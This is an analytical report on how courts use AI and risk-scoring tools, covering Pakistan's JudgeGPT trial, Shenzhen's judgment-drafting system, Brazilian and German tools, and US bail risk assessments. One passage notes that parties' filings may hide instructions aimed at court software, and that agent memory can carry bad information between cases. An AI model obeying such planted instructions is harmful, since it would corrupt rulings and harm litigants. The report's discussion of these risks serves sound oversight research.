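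Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training materials that encourage UK immigration judges to use AI to index and summarise the evidence, create timelines and list the issues in dispute. The output can then go straight into a decision template. The judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver a decision, and they are told not to use AI for analysis. But listing the disputed issues is already a form of analysis, and if the software leaves an argument off the list, the judge may never address it.

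Outsiders can't tell how often that happens. Sargeant's review covered 45 AI and data tools in use or development across courts, government departments, advice services and private providers. The Nuffield Foundation, the charity that commissioned the review, notes in its summary, *Artificial intelligence and justice*, that only a small minority have a publicly available evaluation.

In February 2026, Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting Learned Hand, a program that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The contract is worth roughly $314,000, according to *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters investigation republished by LAist. Six judges and their research attorneys use the program mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to the court's executive officer. In neighbouring Riverside County, seven attorneys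 have access under a $10,000 agreement, mainly for research memos.

The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter and expects it to meet the standards it sets for law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Neither the court nor the company has published any results. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tests use motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows live cases. Tests on old motions can show whether the program's memo reaches the same answer as the judge, but not whether reading the memo first would have swayed the judge. One of the court's judges feared that colleagues would "get stuck to that initial analysis".

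Parties in Los Angeles may not learn that the tool was used in their case. Both courts' policies require disclosure only of documents written entirely by generative AI, so a memo that shapes a ruling goes undisclosed. The contract also covers motions to suppress evidence in criminal trials, though the court says it won't go beyond civil cases until its leadership is comfortable.

India's pilot is the least documented of these. The National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, helped to build the tool, called the Legal Research Analysis Assistant. *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* reports a reply to parliament that gives the tool's status but no test results. The current phase of the national court computerisation programme sets aside 535.7 million rupees for AI and other new technology. The Supreme Court and the High Courts decide how to deploy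 this technology, which may be why Kerala's transcription tool got ahead of the national platforms.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

The strongest evidence about what these assistants do to a court's work comes from Pakistan. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to randomise 1,559 trial judges, about half of the national total, into three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six 90-minute online classes on using it, including how to check its citations.
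- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course and got no access.

Access alone did little to increase use. Judges who took the JudgeGPT classes logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than the group without access. Those who took the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts. The JudgeGPT classes also led judges to use the tool more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, where the classes had warned that invented answers were most likely.

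The main result is that the median district, where about a fifth of judges had taken the classes in the first wave, resolved 6.3 per cent more cases, or 1,848 more a year. Pakistan publishes these records by district, so the researchers couldn't count each judge's cases. Instead, they compared districts with many early-trained judges to districts with few, before and after the classes of spring 2024.

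That estimate looks too big to come from the tool alone. If the whole gain came from the fifth of judges who were trained, each of them would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases. The average judge in the trial decided 115 a month, so that is about 36 extra cases a month for judges who sent JudgeGPT around five prompts a week. Perhaps the classes helped in other ways, or untrained colleagues sped up too. The districts may also have differed to begin with. The order in which volunteers trained was random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not, and districts with more volunteers may have been improving anyway.

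The researchers have some answers to this. They found only small differences in trend between the districts before 2024, and the result held when they left out each region in turn. When they reshuffled the assignments at random 1,000 times, the real estimate was well outside the range produced by chance. These checks make a positive effect more believable, but they do little to confirm its size. The estimated saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT depends on that size.

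A more basic limitation is that the court records end in December 2024, before the two smaller groups started their courses in February 2025. The case figures therefore can't separate the effect of the software from that of the classes, which was the reason for having three groups. The comparison group wasn't free of AI either, since 55 per cent of its judges later described themselves as frequent users of generative AI.

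Appeals per resolved case, a measure of quality, fell by less than 1 per cent, which is too small and uncertain a change to count as an improvement. It does suggest that judges weren't rushing cases in ways that made losing parties appeal more. Reversals by higher courts would be a better test, but they may take years to appear. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a reposted magazine article, points out that the researchers don't report how often JudgeGPT invented material, which is a serious gap for a research tool.

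The chat logs also show what judges typed. In nearly 60 per cent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they told the tool to carry out something they had apparently already decided. In the remaining fifth, they asked it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. This share isn't directly comparable with the two American judges who reported using AI to make decisions, because it counts prompts rather than people. But the American survey relies on what judges were willing to report, and in Pakistan some judges asked an AI research assistant for outcomes without any new software or change of policy.

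## Writing the judgment after the judge has decided

Pakistan's judges could ask a chatbot for anything, including how to decide a case. The courts of Shenzhen, a city in southern China, built an LLM into the software that judges use to manage their cases. Officially, the judge has to decide the case before the software writes the judgment.

### From the filing desk to the draft

According to *从辅助办案到数智原生* (Wu, 2026), a news report on a white paper that the Shenzhen courts published in September, the filing module began a trial run in January 2024. The system went live across the city for civil and commercial cases on 28 June, and modules for administrative and criminal cases followed. The system now covers over 90 per cent of case types. The developers broke a judge's work into 85 procedures, and 40 judges helped to build the system.

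When a claim is filed, the software checks whether it meets the conditions for registration. The software then reads the electronic file and extracts the parties, dates, sums and evidence into an index, which the judge corrects. The courts claim this cuts some reading tasks from a day to tens of minutes. Before the hearing, the software lists the issues in dispute and outlines questions, and during the hearing it analyses what the parties say. A senior judge, Fu Luqi, told Xinhua that the software once flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led the court to ask more questions, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*.

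Drafting comes last. *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat for legislators visiting Shenzhen, describes how the software prompts the judge to rule on doubtful points, then generates a judgment to fit the result the judge has chosen. The software records corrections along the way. In the plumber's case, the judge would confirm that the boiler leaked, choose the legal rule and set the sum at 1,400 euros, and the software would write the reasons.

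The order of the modules fits the stepwise thesis, since filing came before drafting and civil cases before criminal ones. But the gap was only five months, and the whole system took seven months to develop, so the team must have been working on the later stages while the courts were still trying out the first. The Shenzhen courts had only months to watch the filing module before deciding whether to trust an LLM with judgments. These dates cover only this system, and Chinese courts had already used other software, including sentencing tools.

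### Decide, generate, revise

Liu and Li's *How do judges use large language models?* (2024) reports that the Shenzhen judges make an initial decision, have the LLM generate reasons for it, and revise those reasons into the final judgment. Liu and Li argue that this pattern is typical and will stay stable however good the technology gets, because judges remain accountable for the result.

Liu and Li don't think it is safe, though, for a judge to decide first and then have AI write the reasons. A judge who has settled on 1,400 euros gets back a fluent explanation of why 1,400 is right, and would probably have got an equally fluent one for 2,000. If nothing in the file justifies the 600-euro reduction, the AI may supply a plausible sentence about repair costs. Liu and Li expect this to reinforce what judges already believe and so amplify errors and biases. Their experiment with real judges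 produced mixed evidence for this.

The claim about stability describes official policy fairly well. China's Supreme People's Court rules out AI replacing judges however far the technology advances, and Shenzhen's software is supposed not to produce a conclusion by itself. *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (Leng, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Hangzhou, where a 20-minute online hearing ended in a verdict, an LLM then drafted the judgment, and the judge reviewed and signed it. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, and doesn't identify the case, so it is an illustration at best.

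A judge can be fully accountable for a result that the software proposed. Accountability may even encourage judges to rely on the software. Sprick suggests in *AI for China's Courts* that judges with a politically sensitive or difficult case may find it comforting to have AI "share responsibility" and so rely on it too much.

Liu has since helped write guidelines to guard against judges no longer deciding first. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), drafted for the Shenzhen court and three research institutions, covers AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. One risk it lists is a judge ordering the agent to generate the judgment and skipping the fact-finding and legal reasoning. Under the guidelines, the software should intercept such requests, offer no "ruling suggestions", and require a person to confirm every key decision. These safeguards would be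 unnecessary if accountability were enough to keep judges deciding first.

The technology isn't designed around the judge deciding first, either. *JUSTICE* (2026), a research paper on generating judgments, describes the lack of a "Pre-Judge" phase as the main weakness of earlier systems and adds a component that reaches a preliminary ruling before the writing starts. *ChJGBench* (2026), a test for Chinese LLMs, gives the model the parties, the background and the court's findings of fact, then has it decide the outcome and write both the reasons and the ruling.

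Judges with fewer restrictions don't all decide first either. In Pakistan, about as many prompts asked JudgeGPT for the decision or the reasoning as told it to carry out a decision the judge had already made. The second kind fits the pattern Liu and Li describe. Even in Shenzhen, the judge decides first only at the last stage. By then the judge has read an index, a list of issues and a set of questions that the software prepared, so the initial decision isn't free of its influence.

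So the pattern will probably remain the official procedure, at least in China, but judges may drift away from it in practice. The Supreme People's Court was still consulting on new rules for AI-assisted trials in November 2026, and Li was among the academics who spoke. The court's account, *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), reports agreement that judges must lead and that courts must not pursue efficiency alone. It also quotes a suggestion that some of the wording should leave room for future uses.

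Drafts can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Sprick reports that on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal skills, LLMs did well at predicting criminal sentences and calculating damages but much worse at citing and applying specific articles of law, which is most of the work of writing a judgment's reasons. Newer models are presumably better, and Shenzhen connects its system to a legal database so that judges can trace each source. Meng and Liu add that a party's filings may contain invented statutes or hidden instructions to the software, and that an agent with long-term memory could carry bad information from one case into the next.

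### What 744 cases a judge amounts to

Shenzhen's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025, an average of 744 per judge, or 249 more per judge than the year before, according to Wu. Zheng (2026) reports the same numbers in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, citing a post by the court.

An increase from 495 to 744 cases per judge is 50 per cent. If the judges worked the same hours, each case took about a third less time than before. "50% faster" is defensible if it means cases per hour, but many readers will take it to mean half the time, which would have required each judge to close 990 cases.

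It also isn't clear that 495 is the right starting point. Newsgd reported in late 2024 that Shenzhen had 1,173 judges handling over 700,000 cases a year, nearly 600 each. Measured from 600, the rise to 744 is 24 per cent. The 700,000 may include cases that were still open. That would explain the difference, but it would also mean the two averages shouldn't be compared.

The number of judges also seems to have fallen. Dividing 773,828 by 744 gives 1,040 judges, 11 per cent fewer than 1,173. Newsgd reports that in the first three months after the launch, the courts closed 31 per cent more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the average per judge rose by 48.5 per cent, from 33 a month to 49. This implies about 12 per cent fewer judges in the count. Perhaps judges had left or moved to other work, or the courts had stopped counting some who rarely sit. The average judge still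 closed more cases, but the courts' total output grew more slowly than the average per judge.

Several other things could have raised the number of cases per judge:

- More cases came in. The Supreme People's Court's work report (2026) has courts across China closing 8.9 per cent more cases in 2025. For first-instance civil and commercial cases the rise was 18.9 per cent, according to GMT8 Press, in *the national courts will handle 6.791 million first-instance civil and commercial cases* (2026). Courts with a backlog or a rising caseload can raise their output in ways that courts short of cases cannot.
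- The cases may have got easier. A wave of near-identical loan claims would lift the average without anyone working faster.
- Shenzhen changed how it manages trials, set up more specialised teams and gave staff more incentive to close cases. The white paper itself credits these reforms along with the AI.
- Judges may have worked longer hours, or handed more to assistants. Over 3,000 judges and support staff have used the system, so there are perhaps two assistants for every judge.

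Comparing 2025 with 2024 could understate the system's effect, because 2024 already included six months of AI use in civil cases. Wu reports that monthly closures per judge were 60 per cent higher than before the launch. But none of these figures comes with a comparison group.

A judge who worked 250 eight-hour days a year and did nothing except cases would have four hours and two minutes per case with 495 cases, and two hours and 41 minutes with 744. In that time the judge would have to read the file, hold the hearing, decide and check the draft, apart from whatever the assistants do. If the judges had gone from eight-hour to ten-hour days, they would have three hours and 22 minutes for each of the 744 cases, only 17 per cent less than they had with 495.

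Drafting can explain only part of the 81-minute drop. Newsgd reports that the software cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. It had helped with 160,000 judgments by March 2025, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat, and with 678,000 documents by the end of August 2026, according to Wu. That is an increase of about 30,000 documents a month, while the courts closed about 64,000 cases a month in 2025. Even if every document belonged to a different case, at most about 47 per cent of cases got an AI draft. Saving 55 minutes on each of those would cut the average by 26 minutes per case, about a third of the drop. The rest would have to come from faster reading, shorter hearings or something unrelated to software.

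Wu also reports that the rate of appeals fell by 48 per cent and the rate at which higher courts changed rulings or sent them back fell by 65 per cent. These falls are weaker evidence that speed didn't harm quality than they first appear. Part of the drop in appeals probably wasn't special to Shenzhen, because the appeal rate in first-instance civil and commercial cases also fell across the country in 2025, by 19.5 per cent to 2.88 per cent, as Feng (2026) reports in *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*. The fall in reversals is harder to interpret, because judges at both levels of the city's courts use the same system. If it makes the same mistake in the trial judge's draft and in the appeal judge's analysis, the appeal court may not correct it.

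Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reports that 23 local courts in 11 provinces are trying out the system's functions on the national case platform. The Supreme People's Court may soon be able to test the system properly by adding more courts in random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting, but nothing so far suggests that it plans to.

### Hainan, Brazil and Germany

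The largest reported savings come from Hainan, an island province in southern China. *China* (2025), a country profile by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, reports that an AI drafting system at the Hainan High People's Court cut the time to produce judgments by 50 per cent, the time for written judgments by 70 per cent and the time for procedural documents by 90 per cent. It doesn't explain how the court measured these savings or how the first two figures differ. Perhaps the 50 per cent covers the whole process and the 70 per cent only the writing. If so, faster writing alone could have halved the total only if writing originally took about 71 per cent of the time.

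Brazil's courts have built several drafting tools, which vary a lot in how much of the judgment they write. At the Supreme Federal Court, MarIA drafts an opinion's summary and headnote (the short statement of the ruling at the top), and the justices edit them. ASSIS, at Rio de Janeiro's state court, writes a draft decision from the case file and earlier case law when a judge asks for one. At the Superior Court of Justice, Logos helps prepare draft rulings and assess cases. APOIA, which began at the federal appeal court TRF2, summarises files and drafts text.

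Ferrari and colleagues describe what MarIA, ASSIS and Logos do but not how much time they save. They also report that Resolution 615 bars judges from asking generative AI what they should decide and requires a person to review its text before it goes into a decision. Brazil thus makes the judge responsible for deciding before drafting, whereas Shenzhen also tries to build that requirement into the software. A judge who asks ASSIS for a draft before making up their mind breaks the rule, but it is hard to see how anyone would find out.

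Germany's best-known tools deal with mass claims. Frauke, developed for the local court in Frankfurt, helps with air passengers' claims for compensation. It picks out details such as the flight number and the length of the delay and offers the judge passages from the court's earlier judgments. Because judges wrote those passages, Frauke can insert the wrong reason but is unlikely to invent one. OLGA, at the higher regional court in Stuttgart, sorts appeals over rigged diesel emissions by features such as the type of engine so that judges can deal with similar ones together, which makes it closer to VICTOR than to a drafting tool.

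IBM helped develop both. Ferrari and colleagues repeat a claim from an IBM case study that some systems have cut processing time by more than half.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen: 744 cases per judge, up 249 | The courts' white paper, via Wu | Probably an accurate count, but with an uncertain starting point and no comparison group |
| Shenzhen: documents in under 5 minutes, not an hour | Xinhua, via Newsgd | No method given, and it probably leaves out the time to check the draft |
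| Shenzhen: cases closed 38 days sooner by March 2025 | Legislative Council Secretariat, from mainland sources | Second-hand, a simple before-and-after figure |
| Hainan: 50, 70 and 90 per cent less time | Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice | No method given, and unclear what the first two measure |
| Over 50 per cent less processing time | IBM, via Ferrari and colleagues | A vendor's claim |

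The evidence from Pakistan is better than any of these because it includes a comparison group, but even it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the training. Drafting tools very probably save some time, but the published numbers aren't good enough to tell whether they save 10 per cent of a judge's working day or 40 per cent.

### Settings a court can choose

A court that buys a drafting tool has to decide whether the judge must settle the outcome before seeing any text. The draft may pull the judge towards its outcome if they see it first, but a judge who decides first runs into the problem Liu and Li describe, a draft that agrees with them every time. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that interface design affects how judges rely on an LLM's text. An interface might reduce both problems by locking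 in the judge's decision and then showing the strongest argument for the losing side before any reasons for the winning one. This would take a few minutes per case, which is a lot when each case gets only 161 minutes.

Courts also choose whether to log what judges do with a draft. Shenzhen records the software's analysis, the points where the judge decided and the related operations. Such a log could show how many judges signed a draft without changing a word, how long they had it open, and how often they changed the result after reading it. Those numbers would be a direct test of Liu and Li's claim, and Shenzhen could publish them as totals without exposing any one judge. But a log of every edit could also be used to supervise judges, who may respond by making cosmetic changes.

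Ferrari and colleagues write that litigants see the final judgment but not the data or algorithms through which the Supreme People's Court's FaXin model shaped it. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) attribute this to a difference over the purpose of transparency. In China it lets supervising authorities see what judges are doing, whereas in common law countries such as Britain and the United States it lets the parties contest the process. Shenzhen's logs fit the Chinese approach. They can help an inspector find a careless judge, but they don't help a customer find out whether a person wrote the paragraph rejecting the photograph of the leak.

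Common law courts don't always do what is expected of them, and the disclosure rule in Los Angeles is an example. Judges there can reply that they have never told parties which clerk wrote what.

### Whether writing is part of deciding

The case against AI drafting is that a judge hasn't finished deciding until the reasons are written. Some judges say an opinion "won't write" when they find they can't justify a result that seemed right after the hearing. The judge who set the plumber's bill at 1,400 euros might start to explain the 600-euro reduction, find no evidence of what the repair cost, and realise that the sum has to change. If an LLM writes the explanation, the judge may never notice the problem. On this view, the judge leaves some of the deciding to the software even after entering the result in advance, and proofreading doesn't make up for that, because reading a good argument is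 different from trying to construct one.

The standard reply is that judges have long let other people write for them. In American federal courts, law clerks often write the first draft of an opinion and the judge edits it, and few people think the clerks are deciding the cases. Volokh relies on this comparison when he imagines a program starting out as a staff attorney. On this view, if a judge may sign a clerk's draft after checking it, the judge should also be able to sign a checked draft from software that writes at least as well.

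This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that judges must write every word. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the reasons won't hold up. A clerk who can't find the 600 euros in the file will go back to the judge and say so, and will probably have discussed the case beforehand. An LLM that has been given the result will usually just write the paragraph. This is partly a design choice, since developers could have the software report gaps in the evidence, and Shenzhen's already prompts the judge about doubtful points. It is unclear whether it also does this when the gap is in the judge's own reasoning.

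An AI system's errors can also spread further than a clerk's. Clerks have different blind spots, and each works for one judge or a few. Around 1,040 judges in Shenzhen share one system, so a tendency to explain away missing evidence would appear in every district of the city. Hermstrüwer (2026), announcing a talk called *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models*, writes that "the human judge in the loop can only do so much."

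Participants in the Supreme People's Court's consultation raised the training of younger staff as a new problem. A judge who has only ever revised drafts may be less able to spot a weak paragraph in someone else's draft than a judge who has written hundreds of judgments.

A Frankfurt judge is unlikely to discover anything by writing the three-hundredth judgment about a delayed flight, so very little is lost if a tool reuses the court's own paragraphs. Writing the judgment is much more likely to change the result in a case with conflicting witnesses or a new legal question. German courts built their tools for the repetitive cases, while Shenzhen's system covers nearly every type. A sensible middle course would be to let software write the procedural history and undisputed facts in all cases, and have the judge write the few paragraphs on the points the parties dispute.

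## Scoring risk and recommending sentences

Shenzhen's drafting system is supposed to start only after the judge has decided. Criminal courts also use software that recommends an outcome before the judge decides. These tools mostly deal with bail in the United States and with sentence length in China and Malaysia. Researchers have studied the American tools closely because judges may ignore the recommendations and court records show when they do.

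### From a criminal record to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The usual choices are release on a promise to come back, or cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit first. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in dozens of US jurisdictions the judge also gets a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a charitable foundation, paid for the PSA's development.

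The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. It gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violence.

Suppose police arrest a man of 22 for stealing a bicycle. He is already awaiting trial on a minor drug charge, has one conviction for a misdemeanour (a lesser offence) and missed a hearing last year. He has no record of violence and has never served time. The PSA's published weights give him these points:

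| Fact | Points towards missing court | Points towards a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score out of 6 | 4 | 5 |

He also has two of the four points needed for the violence flag. If he had been 23, his new-arrest score would have been 4. If the missed hearing had been a clerk's mistake, his new-arrest score would also have been 4, and his score for missing court would have dropped to 3.

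The software turns the scores into a recommendation by looking them up in a second table, the decision-making framework. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges' reactions to the PSA, describes how courts, prosecutors and public defenders together choose the recommendation for each pair of scores. For scores of 4 and 5, one county's table might recommend release with weekly check-ins and the next county's might recommend cash bail, so a defendant's chances of going home would depend on the county where police arrested him.

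The PSA is a learned model because its weights come from data on past defendants, though a clerk could calculate a score by hand. The local table is rule-based automation. Calling the whole system a prediction hides the policy choices a committee made in setting the table's recommendations.

Imai and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A risk score estimates what happens if the judge releases someone without conditions, but it doesn't estimate whether cash bail would change that outcome. If two defendants both score 5, bail might deter one, but the other might lose a job while in jail and become more likely to offend. A judge who sets bail because of a high score is assuming that bail would reduce the risk.

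A single case can't show whether a risk score was right. PBS Wisconsin followed a defendant in Dane County, Wisconsin, who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended release without conditions, and the commissioner agreed but thought it was a close call. The man came back to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but failed to return that October as he had promised.

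### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. The early version was presumably a paper form with points added by hand. A 2011 state law required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges who departed from that default had to give a reason.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. The actual rise was four points, from 63 to 67 per cent. A third of the people the tool rated fairly safe therefore stayed in jail, at least at first.

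The Intercept (2020) reports a larger initial jump, of 13 points, in the share of people released without posting bail. Both figures could be right if many of those people would otherwise have paid bail. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Stevenson's study of more than a million cases found that missed hearings and pretrial arrests rose along with releases. The gap in detention between Black and white defendants didn't change, after adjusting for regional trends.

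Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Kentucky's judges already had scores, and the new default attached a lenient recommendation to only some scores. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common, although it contained no new information about the defendant.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the state's recommendation gets less of the blame if a released defendant commits a serious crime. On this account, the officials who write the table influence judges by changing how much blame they face for a mistake, and this influence depends little on how well the model predicts. Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

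Risk scores have had larger effects on detention elsewhere. In Travis County, Texas, introducing them led to more release without money bail and less detention before trial, with no rise in violent reoffending (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers 2025, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*).

Since the early 2000s, Virginia's sentencing guidelines have scored people convicted of non-violent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences, and recommended an alternative to prison or jail for those at the lowest risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, and that there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

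The working paper behind that article, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), explains much of the pattern. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but judges regularly spared young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending and a traditional reason for mercy, because courts consider young people less to blame. These departures probably made the sentences worse at preventing crime, but they were errors only if preventing crime is the sole purpose of a sentence. If judges had followed the tool strictly, some people would have stayed out of prison and more young people would have gone there.

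Stevenson and Doleac also found some evidence that racial gaps widened in the courts that relied on the score most. *Judging Risk*, which analysed Virginia's sentencing data and surveyed its judges, found that courts varied widely in how much they used the tool and that judges were sharply divided about it. Two people with the same score could therefore be treated quite differently, which a standard score was supposed to prevent.

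### Showing judges the score at random

Kentucky and Virginia changed the rules for whole classes of defendants, so some of the changes measured there may have had other causes. In a Dane County trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners got the PSA printout in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. In every hearing, they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

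Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. They worked out the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those in which the commissioner never saw it, which shows how often the commissioner would have agreed with it anyway. Imai and colleagues report a similar trial with 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from a file, without a hearing.

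The percentages below are calculated from the two papers' figures.

| Place | Did the judge see the score? | Judge set bail despite a recommendation to release | Judge released despite a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | No | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County | Yes | 11% | 48% |
| Utah | No | 80% | 15% |
| Utah | Yes | 72% | 16% |

Dane County's commissioners were more lenient than the PSA and Utah's judges were much harsher, but in both places disagreement with the PSA was about six percentage points lower when the score was provided. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted 284 disagreements in 943 cases without the score and 232 in 948 cases with it, a fall from 30 to 24 per cent. In Utah, disagreement fell from about 58 to 52 per cent.

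Agreement rates can overstate how far judicial officers defer to a risk score. Dane County's commissioners agreed with the Public Safety Assessment in about 76 per cent of the cases in which they saw it, but they would have agreed in about 70 per cent without it.

Showing the commissioner in Dane County a defendant's PSA score changed some bail decisions but made no measurable difference to what happened afterwards. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among defendants who scored 5 for a new arrest, 45 per cent went without cash bail when the commissioner saw the score and 58 per cent when the commissioner didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Among all defendants, 28 per cent of the PSA group had a new arrest, against 27 per cent of the other group, a difference well within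 chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA wasn't good at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail also seemed to have little effect on behaviour. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave badly if released on a promise but well if they had to pay a small sum. If that is right, even a perfect score could have improved the outcome only for that group.

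When a judge in a trial like this sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that judges with and without the score can still be compared if the score is provided at random, because the two groups of defendants are alike on average. They found that seeing the PSA's recommendations made judges no better at identifying who would be arrested again.

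Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results for the PSA on its own, because no court let it decide. Even so, it would clearly have set more unnecessary bail than the commissioners did. The commissioners did better overall if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.8 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which did better. Llama 3, an open LLM, also did worse than the commissioners, but this is weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger. The researchers call their results an illustration of their method because they used interim data.

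### Judges who override

The best evidence on how judges override risk tools comes from a large mid-Atlantic city with its own tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled there between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended detention for defendants with the highest risk score for a new arrest and some form of release for everyone else. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

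A simple comparison of judges with the tool would be unfair to both, because a judge who releases more people will probably see more of them in trouble. Angelova and colleagues therefore asked how the tool would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. It works like this:

1. They take all the defendants at or below a given score, whom the tool would release first.

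2. Some judges release nearly all of these defendants and others fewer, and the court's shift system assigns cases to judges more or less at random.

3. They plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or got arrested, and extend the line to 100 per cent release. This estimates what would have happened if the court had released the whole group.

4. They repeat this for each score and compare every judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate.

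About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than a random draw would have, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 41 to 97 per cent.

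The other 10 per cent of the judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar, so they must have made better use of information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, and experience made no significant difference.

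About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the tool between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. The judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer, so a court wouldn't necessarily have to give up accuracy to be fairer.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct, but their figures also support releasing everyone. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct, which is about 13.2 for every 100 people arrested. If everyone had been released, the estimated figure would have been 14.7. The judges were therefore jailing 17 of every 100 people to prevent about one and a half cases of misconduct, which was presumably often minor.

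The city's tool beat most judges, while Dane County's commissioners beat the PSA, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues made the tool as lenient as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the commissioners' decisions because of where local officials had set the thresholds. The city's tool also predicted well, nearly matching far more complex models, while the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. A court therefore has to test its own tool on its own defendants to know how far to trust its judges' overrides.

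Judges also use scores for purposes that have little to do with prediction. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large US criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. This fits Albright's idea of cover, since following the tool is the safest choice for a judge when voters are watching.

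### Software that proposes a sentence, and software that checks it

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice dates the first attempt by China's courts to use sentencing software to 2006, when a district court in Zibo, in Shandong province, introduced a program it had developed with a technology company. With such software, the judge usually ticks the relevant factors, such as the blood alcohol level and the damage in a drunk-driving case, and sees the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge may disregard this average.

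Shanghai's High People's Court developed the 206 system with the technology company iFlyTek, and more than 400 officials from the courts, police and prosecution service advised about 300 of the company's staff on legal standards. The system checks that every required piece of evidence is in the file, finds similar cases, and recommends sentences to both prosecutors and judges. According to Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, it uses over 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Prosecutors may show a suspect the predicted sentence while negotiating a guilty plea, so the system can affect cases that never go to a contested trial.

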